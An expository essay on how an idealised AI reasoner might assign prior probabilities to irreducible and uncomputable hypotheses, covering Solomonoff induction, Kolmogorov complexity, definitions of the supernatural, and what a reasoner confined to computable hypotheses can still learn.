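# Prior Probabilities for Irreducible and Uncomputable Hypotheses in AI Reasoning, and What Happens When Priors Are Wrong

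## Priors, complexity penalties and the hypotheses that resist them

In Bayesian reasoning, a prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a hypothesis before looking at some body of evidence. Bayes' rule determines how the evidence should change that probability, but not what the prior should be. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff published a well-known way to set priors, which treats hypotheses as computer programs and gives shorter programs higher priors. Theories of ideal machine reasoning often start from this approach, but two kinds of hypothesis fit it badly. The first kind posits something irreducible, such as a mind that has no simpler parts. The second describes a world that no program can reproduce, such as one with a device that answers questions no computer can answer.

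Both difficulties came up in February 2014 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) criticised AI designs in which the machine models itself as outside the physical world and exchanging bits with it. In the comments, one reader asked that an AI stay open to worlds very unlike the one physics describes. Another, glomerulus, gave the example of a universe that isn't fully reductionistic, where a psychic interferes with the AI's mind. Glomerulus thought this very unlikely but saw no harm in preparing for it.

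Bensinger did see harm, because someone has to give each strange hypothesis a prior, and the usual complexity penalties may not apply in any obvious way to a non-reductive hypothesis, especially if it is also uncomputable. An AI with an odd formalism for such hypotheses might assign a slightly too high prior to "the irreducible witch down the street did it", which he thought could be a big mistake.

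Glomerulus answered that an AI can recover from a prior that is slightly too high. Even an AI that started out 99% sure that the sky is orange would learn better almost at once. But it could not recover from a prior of exactly zero, because no evidence can raise it. Zero also seemed wrong to Glomerulus for irreducible things, because if our universe is a simulation, its programmers could have put powers into it that nothing inside the universe explains. A third commenter, Shmi, asked what anyone would do differently if they believed in a simulation, and suggested that if the answer is "nothing", the belief might as well have probability zero. Glomerulus replied that someone who saw apparent magic should slightly raise their probabilities for simulations, aliens, conspiracies and trickery, and that a person who had set those probabilities to zero could not do so.

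Bensinger then granted that an AI with reasonable priors would demote silly ideas by itself, and he stopped defending the witch example. His second argument was that the people who build an AI have to check its prior before they switch it on, so the prior must be simple enough for a human, or something near human level, to evaluate. A prior that allows stranger thoughts is harder to check. This favors a restricted hypothesis space, and glomerulus's point about evidence doesn't refute it, because the argument concerns what people can verify before any evidence arrives. Bensinger's example of a rule simple enough to check was Kolmogorov complexity, which works only for computable hypotheses. He left open how likely an AI is to meet an uncomputable situation, how badly it would do there, and whether some other measure would cover more hypotheses. But he noted that an AI confined to computable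 hypotheses could still predict what people believe about witches, because brains are computable even when the things they think about are not.

### Bayes' rule in odds and bits

Glomerulus's claim is partly a claim about arithmetic, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. For two hypotheses A and B and evidence E, Bayes' rule reads:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The left side is the odds after the evidence, the first bracket is the odds before it, and the second bracket is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under B.

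An AI that gives "the sky is orange" a prior of 0.99 starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour. Suppose its camera then returns a blue picture, which is 1,000 times more probable if the sky isn't orange. The odds fall to 99 to 1,000, a probability of about 9%. A second picture, independent and equally strong as evidence, lowers the odds to 99 to 1,000,000, a probability of about 0.01%.

Taking the base-2 logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition, with the result measured in bits. Even odds are 0 bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds. The AI starts at +6.6 bits for an orange sky, each picture subtracts about 10, and it ends near −13.3. A prior of zero is minus infinity on this scale, and no finite amount of evidence can raise it. Bits also measure program length, so a rule that subtracts one bit of log-odds for each extra bit of program puts complexity and evidence on the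 same scale. A hypothesis that needs 20 more bits of program than its rival starts with odds of about a million to one against it, and 20 bits of evidence in its favor make the odds even.

### Computable hypotheses and the halting problem

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. In the standard model, which Alan Turing described in 1936, the machine has a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can read the description of any other machine from the tape and do what that machine would do. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory.

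Any record of observations can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. Here, a hypothesis is any assignment of probabilities to these strings in which the probability of a string x equals the probability of x followed by 0 plus the probability of x followed by 1. The hypothesis is computable if some program can calculate those probabilities to any desired accuracy. A hypothesis can be computable even if no program can predict the observations. For example, "each bit is a fair coin toss" is computable because every string of length t has probability 2^-t, which a program can easily calculate.

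Some well-defined problems have no program that solves them. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose someone had written a checker that always correctly prints "stops" or "runs forever". We could then use it to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program p and runs the checker on p with p's own text as input. If the checker prints "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if it prints "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker prints about it, so no checker can always be right.

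Anyone who runs a program that stops will eventually see it stop, but no amount of waiting can prove that a program will run forever. For example, a program could check each even number above 2 in turn and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false, so running it could disprove the conjecture but never prove it.

A halting oracle is an imagined device that gives the right answer for every program. Picture it as a sealed box with a lamp. People feed in all programs in some fixed order, and the lamp shows green for those that stop and red for the rest. The hypothesis "this box is a halting oracle" makes perfectly sharp predictions, one colour for each program. But anything that could calculate those predictions would solve the halting problem, so the hypothesis is uncomputable. (A machine that had such a box to consult would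 face a halting problem of its own, about machines with boxes, and would need a stronger oracle for that.)

### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

How long is a hypothesis? Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, approach the question through two strings of a thousand digits. A row of a thousand 9s has a very short complete description, which is the phrase "one thousand 9s in a row". A thousand random digits have none shorter than the digits themselves. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program p that makes a chosen universal machine U produce it:

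K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The complexity of a hypothesis, K(h), is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. This length varies somewhat with the universal machine, which determines the description language.

This measure of complexity yields a prior if each computable hypothesis h gets the weight 2^-K(h), so that each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no valid program is the beginning of another. Rathmanner and Hutter present the rule as a way to reconcile two old maxims. It follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts, because no computable hypothesis gets a weight of zero, and it follows Ockham's preference for the simplest explanation by giving that one the most weight.

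*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* motivates halving the prior for each extra bit with a picture in which fair coin tosses write the program that generates the world. A given stretch of code n bits long then comes up with probability 2^-n. This rule adds up the probabilities of all the programs for a hypothesis, whereas 2^-K(h) counts only the shortest. Both rules favour short descriptions, but they can rank hypotheses differently.

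The Solomonoff prior is the mixture of all these hypotheses' predictions, each with its weight:

M(x) = Σ 2^-K(h) × h(x)

Here h(x) is the probability that h assigns to the string x, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses in the class. The predicted probability that the next bit after x is b is M(xb)/M(x), where xb is x followed by b. This is the same as updating every hypothesis by Bayes' rule and averaging their predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

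This toy example uses three programs. Program A is 3 bits long and predicts 1 every time. Program B is 5 bits long and treats each bit of data as a fair coin toss. Program C is 10 bits long and predicts 1, 1, 0 over and over. Their prior weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. The table shows each program's share of the total weight as the data 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 come in.

| Program | Length | Before any data | After 1, 1 | After 1, 1, 0 | After 6 bits | After 9 bits |
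|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 1 | 3 bits | 79.5% | 93.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B: fair coin | 5 bits | 19.9% | 5.8% | 80% | 33.3% | 5.9% |
| C: repeats 1, 1, 0 | 10 bits | 0.6% | 0.7% | 20% | 66.7% | 94.1% |

After two 1s, the mixture gives a third 1 a probability of about 96%, mostly because of A. The 0 then rules out A, leaving B and C. C's program is 5 bits longer than B's, so its prior probability is 1/32 of B's. But C predicts every bit with certainty, while B gives each a probability of one half, so each observation doubles the odds of C relative to B. The two are equally probable after five observations, and C is twice as probable as B after six.

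Unlike the toy case, the full mixture has to deal with programs that print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. Because of the halting problem, no procedure can remove all of these programs and keep the rest. The usual construction therefore keeps them, and the probability they would have assigned to the next bit is lost. The result is a semimeasure, whose probabilities may sum to less than 1. The *Technical Introduction* compares the shortfall to the chance that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is less enthusiastic about such interpretations and treats the semimeasure mainly as a formal necessity. The mixture is uncomputable, although a program can approximate its values ever more closely from below.

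This loosening still excludes the halting oracle. The class now includes some leaky hypotheses that a program can approximate only from below. But if a hypothesis's probabilities add up properly, approximation from below is enough to make it computable, because the other strings of the same length must account for the rest of the total, so lower limits on them give an upper limit on the string in question. The lamp's sequence of colours has no leak and no program, so it has no K(h). If a number is needed, the natural convention is to set K(h) to infinity, which makes 2^(−K(h)) zero.

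So the rule gives this hypothesis a prior of zero, which glomerulus called fatal, rather than a steep but finite penalty for strangeness. Sterkenburg observes that the proof that the mixture eventually learns any computable pattern requires only that each computable hypothesis have some positive weight, and he finds it unclear what the preference for short programs adds. In the toy case, C would eventually overtake B from a weight of one in a trillion, but not from zero.

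### What "irreducible" means

The problem with Bensinger's witch differs from the problem with the box with the lamp, and explaining it requires a definition of the supernatural. In *Defining Supernatural*, the historian and philosopher Richard Carrier (2007) argues that "supernatural" does not mean "untestable", though courts and scientists often equate the two. Whatever underlies quantum phenomena may never be observable, but nobody would call it supernatural for that reason. Someone who could move objects by an act of will would have a supernatural power, even if laboratories could measure it carefully.

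Carrier defines naturalism as the view that every mental thing owes its existence and workings entirely to non-mental things, and supernaturalism as the view that at least some mental things do not reduce to non-mental ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Excluding the Supernatural*, calls this the best definition he has seen and restates it as an appeal to "ontologically basic mental things", meaning mental things at the bottom level of what exists. For example, an explanation of why water runs downhill is natural if it appeals to mindless forces, and supernatural if it says that the water wants to be lower and that no mechanism underlies the wanting.

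Carrier distinguishes the natural from the supernatural by imagining two versions of the same thing. A god could be a being as large as the universe, with a body of very fine material whose mindless particles store its thoughts and move other matter. That god would be natural. If any part of its mind were irreducibly mental, it would be supernatural, even if everything else stayed the same. Similarly, a soul that leaves the body at death would be natural if it had a kind of brain made of subtle matter, but supernatural if it had no relevant inner structure and simply possessed memory and thought, the way a body possesses mass.

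Irreducibility alone doesn't make a hypothesis supernatural. Carrier considers wizards who carry torches under water because fire is a basic element that wood can soak up. This is bad science, but he classes it as a natural hypothesis because basic fire has nothing mental about it. His distinction depends on telling the mental from the non-mental, which is disputed. The philosopher Stephen Maitzen has proposed using purposes instead, defining naturalism as the view that whatever has a purpose arises from things that have none. Carrier has since adopted that definition and says it is what he meant all along.

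The fire example is the most instructive one for a theory of priors. Physics also has irreducible things, such as electrons, which have no known parts, but they cause no trouble because a short set of equations covers everything an electron does. The trouble arises when something without parts behaves in complicated ways. Below, a non-reductive hypothesis is one that posits a complex thing, typically a mind, that is not made of simpler non-mental parts. A reductive hypothesis builds every complex thing out of simpler ones. The witch hypothesis is non-reductive because it treats the witch down the street, who talks, plans and bears grudges, as a single basic item.

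### Irreducible and uncomputable are separate properties

A hypothesis can be non-reductive without being uncomputable, and vice versa. Bensinger mentioned the two kinds together, and they are easy to confuse because both seem magical.

Carrier's two souls show that a hypothesis can be irreducible and still computable. Suppose some program can predict the behavior of the soul with a subtle brain from the motions of its particles, and the soul without parts behaves in exactly the same way. The two hypotheses then give the same probability to every possible observation, so the same program works for both. In a simpler example, a witch with a basic, partless mind turns the milk sour on nine Fridays out of ten, and a very short program can calculate the probabilities.

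Carrier said something close to this to a reader of a later post. The reader described a world in which every particle has an irreducible speck of mind but obeys the uniform laws of physics, and objected that the definition would count such a world as supernatural. Carrier agreed that it would, and replied that something irreducibly mental can still follow laws, as a god might. A lawful world can be computable, though it need not be.

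Conversely, a hypothesis can be reductive but uncomputable. An example is a world of particles with a constant of nature whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program stops and 0 if it doesn't. Better instruments reveal more digits. The hypothesis is reductive because nothing in this world is mental and everything complex in it consists of simple parts. It is uncomputable because no program can calculate what the instruments will show.

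Researchers disagree about whether anything like that is plausible. Rathmanner and Hutter think the computable hypotheses include essentially any conceivable natural environment. They write that every known physical system is computable, given a source of true randomness for quantum events. Sterkenburg considers the claim that nature is computable a substantive assumption that is hard to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that nature need not obey the computability restrictions that bind statisticians. Bensinger lists uncomputable processes among the ideas that look bizarre but are at least somewhat plausible. Known physics favours Rathmanner and Hutter's view, but every measurement so far has had finite precision, so a constant like the one above would not have stood out.

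Ordinary physics, in which minds consist of brains, is reductive and (on Rathmanner and Hutter's view) computable. So are the worlds in Bensinger's illustrations, which are grids of coloured tiles that change by fixed rules, with the reasoning agent itself a pattern of tiles. A witch with a partless mind who knows instantly, and by no mechanism, whether any given program will ever stop is both irreducible and uncomputable. Someone who wants a prior for the witch who sours the milk can at least start with a program for her habits, but no such program exists for the witch who answers halting questions.

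## How to set a prior for something said to be irreducible

A short program can reproduce the behavior of a witch who sours milk, but it leaves out her mind, which is what the hypothesis is about. Some writers set the prior for that mind by what the hypothesis predicts. Others set it by how briefly the mind can be named in a language, or by how much its metaphysics assumes. A few think the whole idea is incoherent, which would justify a prior of zero. The choice matters because the same hypothesis can receive a complexity penalty of ten bits under one method and a million under another.

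### Pricing the predictions

In *Occam's Razor*, Yudkowsky considers someone who sees the sequence 0101010101 and blames a witch down the street. Yudkowsky compares explanations using Minimum Message Length, a close relative of Solomonoff's method. In this method, you send a friend a description of a code, followed by the data written in that code. The best explanation is the one that gives the shortest total message.

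Suppose the sequence is 1,000 digits long. "Repeat 01 five hundred times" might take 30 bits. "The witch did it" might take 60, but your friend couldn't reconstruct the sequence from that, so you would also have to send all 1,000 digits, for a total of 1,060 bits. If you added that this witch likes alternating digits, you could send the 30-bit rule instead of the digits, for a total of 90 bits. But then all the predictions come from the rule, and the 60 bits about the witch only lower the prior, by a factor of about a billion billion.

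This method penalises the witch hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour. If she talks, plans and bears grudges, the program must reproduce all of that, and nobody knows how short it could be. Suppose it takes a million bits. That is a large penalty, but evidence could overcome it. If the witch writes letters, and the program encodes them in 2 fewer bits per character than the best rival, the savings offset the penalty after 500,000 characters, about the length of a novel.

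The witch hypothesis may also deserve a smaller complexity penalty. In a comment on *Occam's Razor*, one reader pointed out that the Norse, who blamed thunder on an angry god, already knew about human beings, so their model of the world had to include angry agents anyway. A program that already contains one mind can describe another by referring to the first and listing the differences. It is less clear how much this shortens the description of an irreducible mind. In a reductive model, human minds result from physical laws and a long history, and the program has no separate code for them. A god who has always existed has no such history, so the program must either describe that god's mind in full or copy a human mind from later in the history and edit it. The second program would be odd, but perhaps shorter.

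Some minds might have short descriptions even without special treatment for being irreducible. If computing time doesn't matter, an ideal agent that always takes the best action for its goal can be described in a few lines of mathematics, and omniscience and omnipotence are also short to state. Most of the description's length comes from the goal. If such an agent made our world, the description of its goal has to distinguish this world from all the others it could have made. That takes about as many bits as the laws of physics, and describing the rest of the agent adds a few more. A believer can answer that all these details might follow from one simple goal, such as moral perfection. The full description would then be short, but nobody has derived the laws of physics from a goal.

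Under this method, irreducibility itself doesn't lower a hypothesis's prior, since the same program covers both of Carrier's souls. This doesn't affect an AI that only has to predict, though it leaves open which soul exists. A more practical problem is that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Anyone can show that an estimate of it is too high by writing a shorter program, but no general procedure can show that an estimate is as low as it can go. The claim that the witch requires a long program is therefore partly a guess about programs that nobody has written.

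### Making the mind a primitive

A believer in the witch might object that a mind without parts needs no description of its parts, so a good language would have a single word for it. The standard result about changing languages is the invariance theorem. Write K_U(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x on a universal machine U. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x:

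|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program that makes U simulate V. Putting the interpreter in front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on x.

Suppose there are two programming languages, Plain and Folk. Plain has only ordinary operations, such as adding numbers and repeating steps. Folk has everything in Plain plus an instruction called MIND, which runs a complete adult mind and takes 10 bits to write. Folk also needs one extra bit to mark a program as ordinary Plain code. The table compares the witch's mind with a more mundane explanation of the sour milk, leaving out for now the code that would connect her mind to the milk.

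| Hypothesis | Length in Plain | Length in Folk |
|---|---|---|
| A warm shelf sours the milk | 200 bits | 201 bits |
| The witch's mind | 1,000,000 bits | 10 bits |

In Plain, the shelf starts 999,800 bits ahead, while in Folk the witch starts 191 bits ahead, at odds of more than 10^57 to 1. The theorem holds for this pair of languages, with c at about a million bits, because an interpreter that lets Plain run Folk programs has to contain the code that MIND stands for. But the two sides disagree about those million bits, since one thinks a mind is complicated and the other thinks it is simple. The theorem guarantees only that the description lengths they assign to a hypothesis never differ by more than the length of the code for a mind.

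Averaging the two priors favours the witch. Suppose a reasoner is 99.9% sure that Plain is the right language, gives Folk the other 0.1%, and averages the priors with those weights. The witch's mind then gets a probability of at least 0.001 × 2^-10, or about one in a million. That corresponds to about 20 bits, compared with 10 in Folk and a million in Plain. This complicates Bensinger's hope of a prior simple enough to check. An inspector who looks only at the lengths of the hypotheses would miss the problem, because the mind's code is in the interpreter.

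More ordinary predictions also depend on the language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what should follow a run of zeros. On a "natural" machine, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones, but on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, it is longer. Which program is shorter depends on which operations are primitive, and the theory provides no rule for choosing the machine.

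The usual defence is that Solomonoff priors based on different machines converge as the data come in. Another standard defence, against the complaint that no one can compute the Solomonoff prior, is that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these two defences conflict, because the computable approximations do not always converge. Guaranteed convergence requires a prior that no human or machine can compute, so anyone who needs a usable prior has to accept the influence of the language they choose. Two real AIs, one built on something like Plain and the other on something like Folk, might therefore never agree about the witch, even if they saw all the same evidence.

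Yudkowsky argues against Folk in *Excluding the Supernatural*, saying that it looks simple to us because of how our brains work. When people say that water "wants" to flow downhill, they use their own brains as a black box to predict what the water will do. The word "wants" triggers a lot of neural machinery that they can't see. On this view, MIND is short for humans only because our brains already contain the million bits.

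The commenter on *Occam's Razor* argued instead that the Norse would have done quite badly if they had switched to measuring description length on a Turing machine, because their own language contained useful assumptions about their surroundings. The commenter considered English a fine choice for the same reason, and rejected the thunder god theory because it doesn't hold up, not because its description is long.

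I think both points stand, and they concern different uses of the language. A short word for "mind" helps someone predict neighbours, who do have minds. That success is little reason to use the word for thunder or sour milk, because everything learned so far about neighbours suggests that their minds depend on brains, which clouds and milk don't have.

### What bridge hypotheses add

The table omits the program length needed to connect a mind to the world. The Solomonoff prior weighs programs that print the reasoner's observations, so a program that contains only the laws of physics is incomplete. It also needs a bridge hypothesis, a claim that links states of the modelled world to what the reasoner perceives. For an AI with a camera, the bridge hypothesis has to specify which particles make up the camera and how the state of its sensor translates into bits.

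Each bit of the bridge lowers a hypothesis's prior as much as a bit of physics does, which can distort the comparison. Suppose one hypothesis has 2,000 bits of laws and a 10,000-bit bridge, while a rival has 5,000 bits of laws and a 4,000-bit bridge. The rival gets the higher prior because its total is 3,000 bits shorter, even though its physics is more complicated. If both had the same bridge, its length would cancel and only the laws would matter. A hypothesis that treats the AI's perceptions as the basic things needs almost no bridge, but it has to explain without physical objects why those perceptions are so orderly, for example why an apple that rolls behind a box comes out the other side.

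MIND runs a mind, but a program for an irreducible witch needs further bridges to specify what she perceives and how her decisions move matter. "Milk" and "sour" refer to complicated arrangements of molecules, so a law that milk turns sour when she wills it has to define both in terms of particles. A witch with a brain, eyes and hands needs no separate code for this, because the same physics that covers everything else connects her to the jug. If the irreducible witch's bridges take 50,000 bits, the warm shelf is a far more probable explanation, even in Folk.

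A believer could shorten the bridges by defining milk and sour milk in terms of what the witch would recognise. The program would search for whatever she would recognise as milk and change it into whatever she would recognise as sour milk. The prior allows this because it doesn't penalise long computations, but the program still needs a bridge from the particles to what she perceives. Telepathy avoids most of this difficulty because a law that connects one basic mind directly to another doesn't need to refer to physical things like milk.

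### Pricing the metaphysics

Some philosophers set the prior by what a hypothesis claims about reality, without measuring programs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism*, Paul Draper compares two broad views. Source physicalism holds that the physical world came first and caused the mental world to exist. Source idealism holds that the mental world came first and caused the physical one.

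Draper argues that the two views are equally probable intrinsically, before any evidence. They are equally specific and have the same ontological commitments, since each includes a physical world and a mental one. Neither has a more elegant formulation, and each seems as coherent and intelligible as the other. They differ only about which world depends on the other. If Hume was right that we can discover causal dependence only by observation, that difference can't affect a probability assigned before any observation.

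Despite this symmetry, theism has a much lower prior than source physicalism. Theism as Draper discusses it is a very specific form of source idealism, with a single mind that is all-powerful, all-knowing, eternal and morally perfect. Suppose, for illustration, that source physicalism and source idealism each have a prior of 0.4, leaving 0.2 for the possibility that neither is true. If each of those five further claims has a probability of one quarter given the ones before it, theism's prior is 0.4 × (1/4)^5, or about 0.0004. Source physicalism is then about 1,000 times more probable. Draper adds that the total evidence doesn't offset this difference. For example, the existence of consciousness may favour theism, but the close dependence of conscious states on the brain favours source physicalism.

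A factor of 1,000 is only about 10 bits, which is the penalty in Folk. I don't think that is a coincidence, though the match is exact only because of the numbers I chose. Draper penalizes each extra claim about the mind, but he gives "mental" itself no larger penalty than "physical". His claim that neither view has a more elegant formulation assumes a language in which both words are short. Someone who writes in Plain would reject that assumption.

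Draper's argument also doesn't quite assign a prior to irreducibility. Source physicalism concerns where minds come from, not what they consist of, and Draper says explicitly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a dualist can accept it. A witch whose partless mind came into being because of her parents' bodies would be irreducible but compatible with source physicalism. The argument therefore bears more directly on an uncreated god than on such a witch.

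Critics have mostly attacked the symmetry. *Draper's Reply to Welty* (Draper, 2014) describes opponents such as Alvin Plantinga and Greg Welty, who can't imagine how the physical could produce the mental but can easily imagine the reverse. One of Draper's physicalist colleagues has the opposite intuition, because he thinks he sees matter produce minds in nature and has never seen thinking alone create an object. Draper replies that what we see in nature is irrelevant to an intrinsic probability. Production in either direction is hard to imagine if minds and matter are different substances, and easier if everything is of one kind.

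In 2007, Plantinga objected to Draper's earlier argument that naturalism is simpler than theism. According to Internet Infidels, a website that hosted the debate, he held that "epistemic naturalness" matters rather than simplicity in the sense of uniformity, and that theism is the more epistemically natural view. I don't think this settles the disagreement, because people who disagree about minds will probably also disagree about what is natural to believe.

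In *Fundamentality and the prior probability of theism*, Wilson (2018) objects more precisely. Draper's theory makes a hypothesis's intrinsic probability depend on its modesty, or how little it claims, and its coherence. Wilson argues that, given considerations of fundamentality, the equality of the two source views needs more defence. A version of Ockham's razor from Jonathan Schaffer, whose work Wilson cites, can illustrate the problem. On that version, only fundamental entities count against a theory, and entities derived from them do not. Draper's two views have the same total inventory, but if we count only the basic items, we have to compare basic physical things, which for a physicist might be a short list of particle types, with basic mental things, which for a theist might be a single mind. There is no reason to expect the totals to match.

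*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* offers a way to turn such comparisons into numbers. The essay objects that Solomonoff's rule measures the syntax of a theory in an arbitrary language, when what we care about is what the theory says exists and how uniform its laws are. It proposes to give equal priors to broad theories about the basic entities, and then to divide each theory's share equally among the specific hypotheses within it:

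P(h) = P(T) × P(h | T)

Here T is the broad theory and h is a specific hypothesis that fills in the properties of its basic entities. A theory with many adjustable properties divides its share of prior probability among many specific hypotheses, so each has a low prior even without a penalty on the theory for complexity.

We can apply this to a theory of particles alone and a theory of particles plus one irreducible mind, each with a prior of one half. If specifying the mind's character takes a million yes-or-no properties, any particular witch gets a prior of at most 2^-1,000,001, roughly the same as in Plain. But the vague claim that there is some irreducible mind keeps its prior of one half. A believer can also insist that a partless mind has only one property, being this witch, and then the witch keeps the one half too.

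The essay concedes that it isn't clear what counts as a broad theory. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's astronomy could be two theories or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. Similarly, if the witch, the ghost and the god count as three theories, particles alone start with only a quarter of the probability. Commenters also pointed out that Solomonoff's rule already follows from indifference among all programs of a given length as that length grows, and that a universal machine can be designed to read descriptions of basic entities directly. The essay replies that indifference among programs depends on the language, whereas the properties of basic entities might offer a less arbitrary starting point. It also suggests that the best available method might be Solomonoff's rule in a language suited to describing what exists, but someone would still have to decide whether that language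 includes MIND.

### Calling the hypothesis incoherent

If "irreducible mind" doesn't mean anything, we can't assign it a prior. Yudkowsky comes close to this view in *Excluding the Supernatural*. He asks what we would observe if a Boeing 747 had a fundamental existence of its own, apart from the quarks that make it up. If nobody can answer, observation can't rule the idea out. If somebody does write down all the rules for such a world, Yudkowsky sees no reason why they wouldn't reduce to another list of basic things and their interactions.

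Yudkowsky then argues that people in a reductive universe can't concretely imagine a non-reductive one. Their brains are made of quarks, so any prediction they make is one that a system of quarks can make. Every irreducible God anyone can propose therefore has a matching reductionist model, such as an alien with a reducible mind and the same predicted behaviour. His example is the claim that Jehovah parted the Red Sea. If archaeologists search the site and find no skeletons or armour, that counts equally against an irreducible mind and an alien with nanotechnology.

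This matching model is useful even to someone who rejects the charge of incoherence. It lets an AI represent the testable part of a supernatural claim without any special formalism, then raise or lower that part's probability in response to evidence. But the argument doesn't show that the irreducible version should have a probability of zero. Yudkowsky says we should expect such hypotheses to be incoherent to the extent that we believe reductionism, and that if one turned out to be true, we would presumably find it was conceivable after all.

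*Methodological naturalism in the sciences* argues that the concepts of natural and supernatural are hopelessly obscure, and that explicitly supernaturalist theories such as creationism are incoherent because they presuppose the distinction. This argument may work against a theory that depends on the word "supernatural", but it works less well against the claim that a mind without parts sours the milk, which doesn't use the word.

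Yudkowsky soon withdrew his claim that evidence could never favour irreducibility because a reducible brain could always make the same prediction. Benja Fallenstein replied that a test might still have a result that is much more probable in an irreducible world, even if it couldn't prove irreducibility. Fallenstein compared this to a universe whose physics allows a hypercomputer, a machine that can do things no Turing machine can, although human brains make no use of it. In *Psychic Powers*, Yudkowsky agrees and gives telepathy as his own example. One simple law could link the beliefs in different minds if beliefs are basic, but if they are complicated patterns of neurons, telepathy needs an elaborate mechanism that nobody has a reason to expect.

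For illustration, suppose the odds against irreducible minds are a billion to one, or about −30 bits. If minds are irreducible, telepathy has a probability of 1 in 32. If they aren't, only the matching reductionist models predict telepathy, and together they have 2^-50 of the probability assigned to reductionism. Telepathy is then 2^45 times as probable if minds are irreducible, so discovering it moves the odds from −30 bits to +15, or about 33,000 to 1 in favour. The matching models predicted telepathy perfectly but started with too little probability. A reasoner who had given irreducible minds a prior of zero would have to accept one of those models despite its low prior.

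In practice, the evidence is usually a report of telepathy, and fraud or a badly run experiment can produce such a report at a much higher rate than 2^-50. Yudkowsky remains confident that psychic powers don't exist, despite experiments that purportedly found them.

His argument also depends on the language. If the prior depends only on predictions, "beliefs are basic and a law links them" and the matching reductionist model are the same program with two labels, so telepathy can't favour one over the other. Telepathy can favour one only if the prior also takes account of which things are basic. Yudkowsky accepts this when he writes that discovering telepathy would show that the naive version of Occam's razor, which treats a belief as one simple thing, is better calibrated than the naturalist's version. In the terms used above, telepathy would be evidence for Folk over Plain.

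Philosophers of science have a similar debate about whether science can consider the supernatural at all. *Does Science Presuppose Naturalism (or Anything at All)?* (Fishman and Boudry, 2013) examines the common view that gods, ghosts and extrasensory perception lie outside science's domain even if they exist, and Martin Mahner's more radical view that science is committed to naturalism a priori. Fishman and Boudry have both argued elsewhere that supernatural causes would be detectable if they affected the physical world. For example, if praying for the sick worked, a careful trial could show it.

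A passage quoted in *Maarten Boudry on Methodological Naturalism*, a forum discussion, distinguishes two reasons for sticking to natural explanations. The intrinsic reason is that science is not equipped for anything else. The provisory reason, which Boudry and his colleagues defend, is that natural explanations have kept succeeding while supernatural ones have failed. For an AI, accepting the intrinsic reason amounts to leaving irreducible minds out of the hypothesis space, which has the same effect as a prior of zero. Accepting the provisory reason means giving them a positive prior, lowered by the poor record of supernatural explanations.

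The AI could calculate a prior from that record. Suppose natural and supernatural explanations have competed in 1,000 past cases, and the natural one won every time. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a supernatural explanation a probability of 1 in 1,002 in the next case, which is again about 10 bits. This estimate depends on the assumption that the next case resembles the earlier ones. The AI would also have to divide that probability among all the witches, ghosts and gods that might have soured the milk.

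## How a reasoner limited to computable hypotheses fares in an uncomputable world

No program can reproduce the witch who answers halting questions, so the Solomonoff prior gives her a probability of zero. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, tells a story about what could go wrong. An advanced alien civilization contacts Earth and announces that some fundamental laws of physics are uncomputable. The aliens claim to make black boxes that work as halting oracles, answering one query per hour. They give away one sample and offer to sell more at a reasonable price, but nobody may open the boxes.

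Earth's best scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing that contradicts the aliens' claim. Many people are ready to buy boxes for their families. But the AI in charge of protecting Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Because it reasons with the Solomonoff prior, it declares that the probability that halting oracles can exist is zero and that the sample must have answered every query correctly by chance.

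Dai concludes that Solomonoff's rule doesn't fully capture how people learn from evidence, because enough evidence could convince people that a box solves the halting problem, whereas the rule assigns that zero probability whatever the evidence. A prior based on computers with halting oracles has the same problem, because it assigns zero probability to the stronger oracle needed to solve the halting problem for those computers.

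### What gets a probability of zero

The AI is right that its prior gives the oracle hypothesis zero, since that hypothesis isn't in the mixture. The prior also gives zero to any infinite sequence that no program can produce. But the AI only ever sees finite strings, such as the 8,760 colours in a year of hourly answers. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) relies on the fact that M(x) is above zero for every finite string x, which holds because a program can always contain the string and print it. So no finite run of the box's answers has zero probability under the AI's prior, and the AI can always update on what it sees.

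A prior limited to computable hypotheses doesn't rule out uncomputable data in general. A fair coin tossed forever almost certainly produces a sequence that no program can print, because there are far more infinite sequences than programs. An AI that favours the fair-coin hypothesis is therefore nearly certain that it is watching an uncomputable sequence, though it can't give a positive probability to any particular one.

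Some of the hypotheses in the mixture M are uncomputable. Sterkenburg points out that one of them is M itself, a semimeasure whose probabilities can sum to less than one. The hypothesis that the data follow the Solomonoff prior therefore has positive weight.

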